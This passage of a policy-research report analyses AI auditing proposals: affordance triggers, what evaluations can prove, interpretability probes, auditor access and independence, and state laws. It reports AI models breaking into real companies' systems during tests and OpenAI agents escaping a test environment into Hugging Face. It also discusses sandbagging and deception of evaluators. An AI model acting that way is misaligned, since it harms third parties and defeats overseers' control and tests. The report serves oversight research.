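Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They set capabilities and propensities aside because they think researchers don't yet understand well enough how these contribute to a loss of human control. They focus instead on three things outside the system that policymakers can act on now: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what people use a system for and where. Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with its affordances.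 For example, an email account is an affordance, and authority to draft messages but not send them is a permission.

The resulting advice is that developers and users should ask whether a setting is high-stakes, such as the military, critical infrastructure or AI research, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. They should give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and work out what each affordance makes possible.

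This departs considerably from the 2023 paper, in which the need for auditing rises with capabilities as well as affordances. Capabilities are also harder to leave out than the *Playbook* suggests, because working out what an affordance makes possible requires knowing what the system can do with it. The text terminal in the 2023 paper's example is a minor affordance for a weak model but a major one for a persuasive model. An assessor who assumed the worst about every system would have to refuse affordances that are harmless in practice.

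Stix and colleagues expect limits on affordances to come under pressure over time. Companies and governments have economic and strategic reasons to give AI systems broader affordances and permissions in more important settings, and future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Even if alignment were solved, ordinary malfunctions could still cause this loss of control. Restricting affordances can therefore improve safety now, but the restrictions may not last.

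Both papers come from Apollo, and Sharkey is also an author of the one on internal deployment, so they show that Apollo kept using the concept, not that others adopted it. Kwon and Casper provide slightly better evidence of wider uptake. They refer to the "expanded affordances" of internal systems and cite *AI Behind Closed Doors*, but they don't cite the 2023 paper, and they thank one of Apollo's authors for feedback.

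### Affordances in the European code

The word "affordances" also appears in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to set out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code has providers of the most capable models consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances when they look for sources of serious risk.

The terms "capabilities", "propensities" and "affordances" all appear in Apollo's framework, but this is weak evidence that the Code's drafters took them from it. Shevlane and colleagues had already paired capabilities with propensities, and "affordance" is an old term from psychology. Kwon and Casper discuss the Code in detail without tracing its vocabulary to Apollo.

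The Code contains something close to the trigger Apollo wanted. As Kwon and Casper describe it, providers must evaluate models throughout their lifecycle, including when affordances change. They must also update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially. The Code's example of such a change is access to additional tools, so it evidently uses "capabilities" in Apollo's contextual sense.

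The Code differs from Apollo's proposal in two important ways. Under the Code, the provider judges whether a change is material, whereas Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of every proposed change. The Code's affordance rules also apply only to models that the AI Act already treats as posing systemic risk, which it decides largely by compute. The efficiency problem with compute thresholds therefore affects the affordance rules too. Unless a capable model below the threshold is designated by another route, it will not come under these rules, whatever new tools it is given.

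### A test of the affordance trigger

The incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, through an internet connection that nobody knew was open, are a good test of Apollo's framework. Anthropic doesn't discuss them in Apollo's terms, so applying the framework to them is this report's own interpretation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving four models and seven test runs. The prompts all stated that the model had no internet access. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

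Using release as the trigger would not have helped, because Anthropic runs these tests before release, and one of the models was an internal research model. A compute threshold would have helped little more, because it would have required evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the incidents happened during such evaluations.

Affordances clearly mattered, since Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Yet Apollo's main recommendation would have failed too, because it applies to proposed changes in affordances and nobody had proposed this change. The framework as a whole covers such a case only because it also includes security audits. Auditors should check the connections a system actually has, because the developer's list of approved ones may be wrong.

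The incidents also show what the *Playbook* misses by setting propensities aside. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same kind of situation, so the difference probably lies in the models themselves. Anthropic is unsure how well its simulations predict real-world behaviour, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

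Permissions also depend on propensities, because telling a system what it may do helps only if the system tends to comply. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. When software enforces the limit instead of leaving compliance to the system, Sharkey and colleagues call it a guardrail.

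### When the tools change every day

The most practical objection to an affordance trigger is that developers change affordances all the time. Sharkey and colleagues want the audit of each proposed change to include risk assessments, scenario planning and evaluations, and they set no minimum size for the changes that need an audit. Read literally, their proposal would require all of this before a developer could add a calendar plugin. Auditing every change this way would either halt product work or become a formality.

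Exempting small changes creates the opposite problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January and then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, but the company can truthfully say that no single change was material.

One solution, which the 2023 paper doesn't propose, is to compare a system with its last audited state rather than with the day before. An auditor could test it with the widest set of affordances the developer expects to grant, $a_{\max}$. If $B(a)$ is again the set of behaviours possible with affordances $a$, and if extra tools never take a behaviour away, then

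$$a \subseteq a_{\max} \;\Rightarrow\; B(a) \subseteq B(a_{\max}).$$

Ten optional tools give 1,024 possible combinations, but the auditor would concentrate on the one that includes all ten. The developer could then add and remove tools within the approved set, and would need another audit only to go beyond it. Small changes couldn't add up unnoticed, because each would count against the same limit.

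This would make the trigger workable but not foolproof. Testers may fail to find a behaviour that is in $B(a_{\max})$. Fine-tuning or a new system prompt also produces a different system, to which the old result may not apply. Somebody still has to check that the system stays within the approved set, which is what went wrong in Anthropic's tests. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable records of system changes, though regulators would need enough technical staff to interpret them.

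Kwon and Casper also suggest triggers based on what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, runs with reduced safeguards or performs work that the company relies on. The first two are in effect affordance triggers, and they would exempt the calendar plugin, but a regulator would depend on the company to report them honestly. A limit on the total computation a system uses while running would be easier to verify, but it could cover systems that do a lot of harmless work and miss ones that do serious damage with very little computation.

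## Reception of the auditing proposals: what audits can show and who acts on them

Once something triggers an audit, the auditor has to find out what the system can do, and somebody has to act on the findings. Sharkey and colleagues warn auditors not to overstate what behavioural evaluations guarantee, because observing a system's behaviour can show that it has a capability but not that it lacks one. They hope that interpretability will eventually let auditors show that a capability is absent.

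### What an unsuccessful test proves

Suppose an evaluator gets a system to attempt something dangerous 300 times and it fails every time. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only those values of $p$ that make 300 failures in a row less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^{300} < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

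The success rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a product that received a million such requests would succeed nearly 10,000 times. Even this weak result holds only if later users approach the task as the evaluator did.

Audits often don't show the full extent of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of vulnerability. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. In Apollo's terms, the 5% described the model's contextual capabilities in one set-up. An evaluator who took it for the model's absolute capability would have underestimated that capability by a factor of at least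 14. Evaluators can use Apollo's terms to identify this mistake, but not to estimate the size of the error before someone builds the better scaffolding.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability. They think evaluators could still assess misuse, at least in principle, because they need only find whatever an attacker could find. As long as the weights stay secure, evaluators can also do things attackers can't, such as fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task or testing a version without safety training. A misaligned system acting on its own is harder to assess, since it might use abilities that no evaluator has found. It might also deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Fine-tuning a system on examples of success may defeat sandbagging, but this isn't possible for attacks that humans haven't invented yet, because there are no examples to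 train on.

They also doubt that evaluators will get much warning of dangerous abilities. Sharkey and colleagues propose assessing slightly smaller systems first, but this helps only if milder "precursor" abilities appear before the dangerous ones and evaluators test often enough to notice them. A single underlying improvement could produce both at once.

The case against relying on behavioural tests is sound, and Apollo had largely accepted it a year earlier. One part of it is now out of date. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that researchers lacked even theoretical approaches to measuring propensities, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have since measured mild ones such as risk aversion. More importantly, the case covers only methods based on observed behaviour, so it leaves open whether interpretability can do better.

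### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability has improved since 2023, but it doesn't yet let auditors prove that a capability is absent. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes, which are small neural networks that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its reply is a lie. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random lie a higher suspicion score than a random honest reply, so guessing would get 0.5.

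With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, where the model was told to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average fell to 0.67. In one setting, models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions. There the probes scored 0.49 on a Llama model and 0.47 on a Mistral model, no better than guessing. An auditor looking for a new kind of deception has no labelled examples of it, so the lower scores are more relevant.

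Probes also do less than Sharkey and colleagues had in mind, because they pick up statistical signs of a lie without explaining the algorithm that produced it. Goyal and colleagues mention a more encouraging result, a 2025 auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But the training data may have helped as much as the weights, and finding a hidden objective again shows only that one is present. Neither result would let an auditor certify that a system has no hidden objective.

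### Harm that arises between components

An auditor could understand a model well and still miss a danger in the product built around it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditing components separately overlooks how they affect one another. In their invented example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic response, and the employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report. Every component could pass its own audit. An audit of the finished product might reveal the bad outcome but not its cause, and typically no single company can see the whole chain.

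Apollo's framework partly addresses this complaint, because it treats the model, its prompts and its retrieval database as one system. But it mostly assumes a single developer who proposes changes and answers for them. In the example, the company that runs the classifier might alter it without the chatbot's developer knowing. Agents that choose their own tools make auditing harder still, since nobody can inspect a particular combination of components before the agent assembles it. Neumann and Singh give a good reason to test whole products, but they don't measure how often interactions between components cause harm or establish how much auditors currently miss.

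### How much access auditors need

Some researchers reply to the sceptics that auditors have had too little access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), including Sharkey and two others from Apollo, observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the outside audits known at the time relied mainly on black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, so an auditor can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, and use interpretability tools. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which help an auditor trace a problem to its source.

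Developers worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since finding no problems means much less if the auditor could only query the model.

Their paper shows that deeper access permits more kinds of test. Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps. They varied the access to a model's internals ($\ell$), the number of queries ($n$) and the size of the auditor's probe ($p$), which stands in for computing power. For each combination they recorded the best score that any of their probe designs achieved:

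$$P(\ell,n,p) = \max_{h}\ \text{score}(h;\ \ell,n,p),$$

where $h$ is a probe design. Combinations with equal $P$ form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If the same curve passes through "high access, few queries" and "low access, many queries", an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

| Audit task | Models tested | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
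| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detecting that a developer has swapped in the answer to another query | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises average AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detecting lies of a familiar kind | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer adds 0.13 AUROC, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

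Apollo's framework excludes fairness, so the two detection tasks are more relevant to it. Access matters most in both. On average, lie detectors built with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored higher (0.92) than those built with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). A developer could therefore help an auditor considerably by giving access to a small part of the model. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit.

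The evidence is limited because the classifiers were tiny and the lies came from a benchmark. For some unfamiliar kinds of lie, more access or more data made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the training examples too closely. Deeper access makes better audits possible, but auditors may still fail to recognise dangers they have never seen.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop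 holding, for instance after a major change to the system.

### Acting on the results

Sharkey and colleagues write that there is "little purpose" in evaluating dangerous capabilities without an enforceable plan for bad results, such as pausing training or blocking deployment. Some plans could be written into the training software so that training stops automatically. They go slightly too far, since results can also inform regulators, customers and other developers. But they are right that a warning the developer is free to ignore offers weak protection, especially when the test itself carries risks.

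In a November 2023 post accompanying the paper, Apollo Research noted that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations, and wanted regulators to be able to enforce them. An incident in 2026 shows how little authority outsiders can still have. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

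In the companion post, Apollo also acknowledges that audits can do harm by creating false confidence or giving developers an excuse to neglect their own safety work. Tests can become optimization targets. Even if nobody trains a system to pass them, developers keep the systems that do, and these may include the ones best at deceiving the tester. Apollo suggests keeping some tests secret and using them rarely.

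This is in tension with Apollo's argument that good tests give developers many attempts at alignment. A developer who reruns a test after every fix learns from it, but the test gradually becomes less useful as an independent check. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that audits inside the development cycle can become a way to patch individual failures, and they want auditors to report a failure even if the developer fixes it before release. Auditors should therefore use different tests from the ones developers learn from, so that they can still find problems developers have missed or hidden.

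Manheim and colleagues also disagree with Apollo about standards. Sharkey and colleagues regard compliance audits as the ideal where they are possible, but Manheim and colleagues call the creation of fixed standards "actively harmful" because competing rules multiply and quickly go out of date. They want a permanent board to keep revising the standards and advise auditors on new cases. They also want auditors to establish the facts, and lawmakers and regulators to decide what is acceptable. This is compatible with enforceable action plans, as long as the auditor doesn't write them.

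### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The 2023 paper takes no position on who should audit, though it favors having both internal and external auditors. The companion post argues that an auditor with only a few major customers has a reason to please them, as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Apollo proposes that regulators choose the auditors instead.

Brundage and colleagues find the same weakness in current practice. Developers take part voluntarily, so an auditor who offends one may lose access to its next model. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least ten to meet the lower limit and seven to meet the higher one, which is difficult with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, funds run by regulators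 and levies on the industry, but recommend none because there is little evidence. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Letting regulators choose the auditor would remove much of the auditor's incentive to please the developer. But the developer could still obstruct an unwelcome auditor unless the law also guaranteed access.

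Apollo has a stake in mandatory external audits because they would create demand for its services. In the companion post, it acknowledges that auditors may lobby for more regulation when they should lobby for good regulation, but says AI had far too little regulation anyway. Apollo published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it thought this was the best way to pursue its mission. The change makes its earlier warning about dependence on customers more relevant to Apollo itself. The published norms help outsiders judge that risk but don't change where Apollo's money comes from.

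Apollo staff co-wrote both *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so those papers aren't fully independent support for Apollo's views. Goyal and colleagues work at universities, which makes their measurements more useful on this point.

### What the law now requires

American states have adopted some of Apollo's milder proposals. Sharkey and colleagues wanted developers to protect whistleblowers, report incidents, and either publish their alignment strategies or show them to auditors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is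 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The reporting duties are narrower than those Apollo proposed. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Sharkey and colleagues asked for mandatory reporting of safety and security incidents without that restriction. An escape from a test environment is the sort of early warning their framework depends on.

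As these sources describe them, none of the three laws requires approval before a training run, a risk assessment before a company publishes capabilities research, tracking of every copy of a highly capable model, or certification for auditors who run the riskiest tests. They also don't require an outside audit whenever a system's affordances change.

An annual schedule also suits some of Apollo's five kinds of audit better than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audits of models cost the most and go out of date the fastest, while audits of governance cost the least and last the longest. They note that major models are released roughly every 110 days, or about three times a year. An annual capability test could therefore miss two models out of three. Developers mostly commission outside checks of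 particular model capabilities and conventional security, and there is little evidence of any on governance, so an annual governance audit would fill a gap.

### Citations and the question of feasibility

Among independent authors, Manheim and colleagues cite the 2023 paper twice in passing, once as an example of work on auditing for safety and once, alongside two other works, for the idea of auditing models during training. Neither citation concerns affordances. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* also list the paper in their references. There appears to be no substantial published critique of the paper itself.

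The most obvious objection is that an analysis that ignores costs can't establish that its proposals are practical. Sharkey and colleagues set aside cost and politics, yet maintain that regulators could adopt everything they propose. Leaving out both is reasonable in a list of options, because it shows lawmakers what they would give up by choosing something weaker. Political limits can also change quickly, as the Illinois law shows.

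Some of the proposals also depended on tools that didn't exist, such as good models for predicting how much capability a phase of training would add. The companion post is more careful, treating affordable auditing as an assumption that could turn out false and calling for urgent research on how to fund auditors.

Staffing is another constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees focused on evaluating frontier AI for safety, about 15 to 20 of them at Apollo. They think the workforce could probably grow enough to cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but couldn't immediately meet demand if they all wanted the highest. It also couldn't review every new tool that every developer adds.

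Some of Apollo's proposals are therefore much more practical than others. Incident reporting needs no scientific advance, and security and governance audits can draw on skills that other industries already have. A regulator could also start requiring approval for training runs fairly soon, if lawmakers allowed it. Justifying a refusal would be harder, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training.
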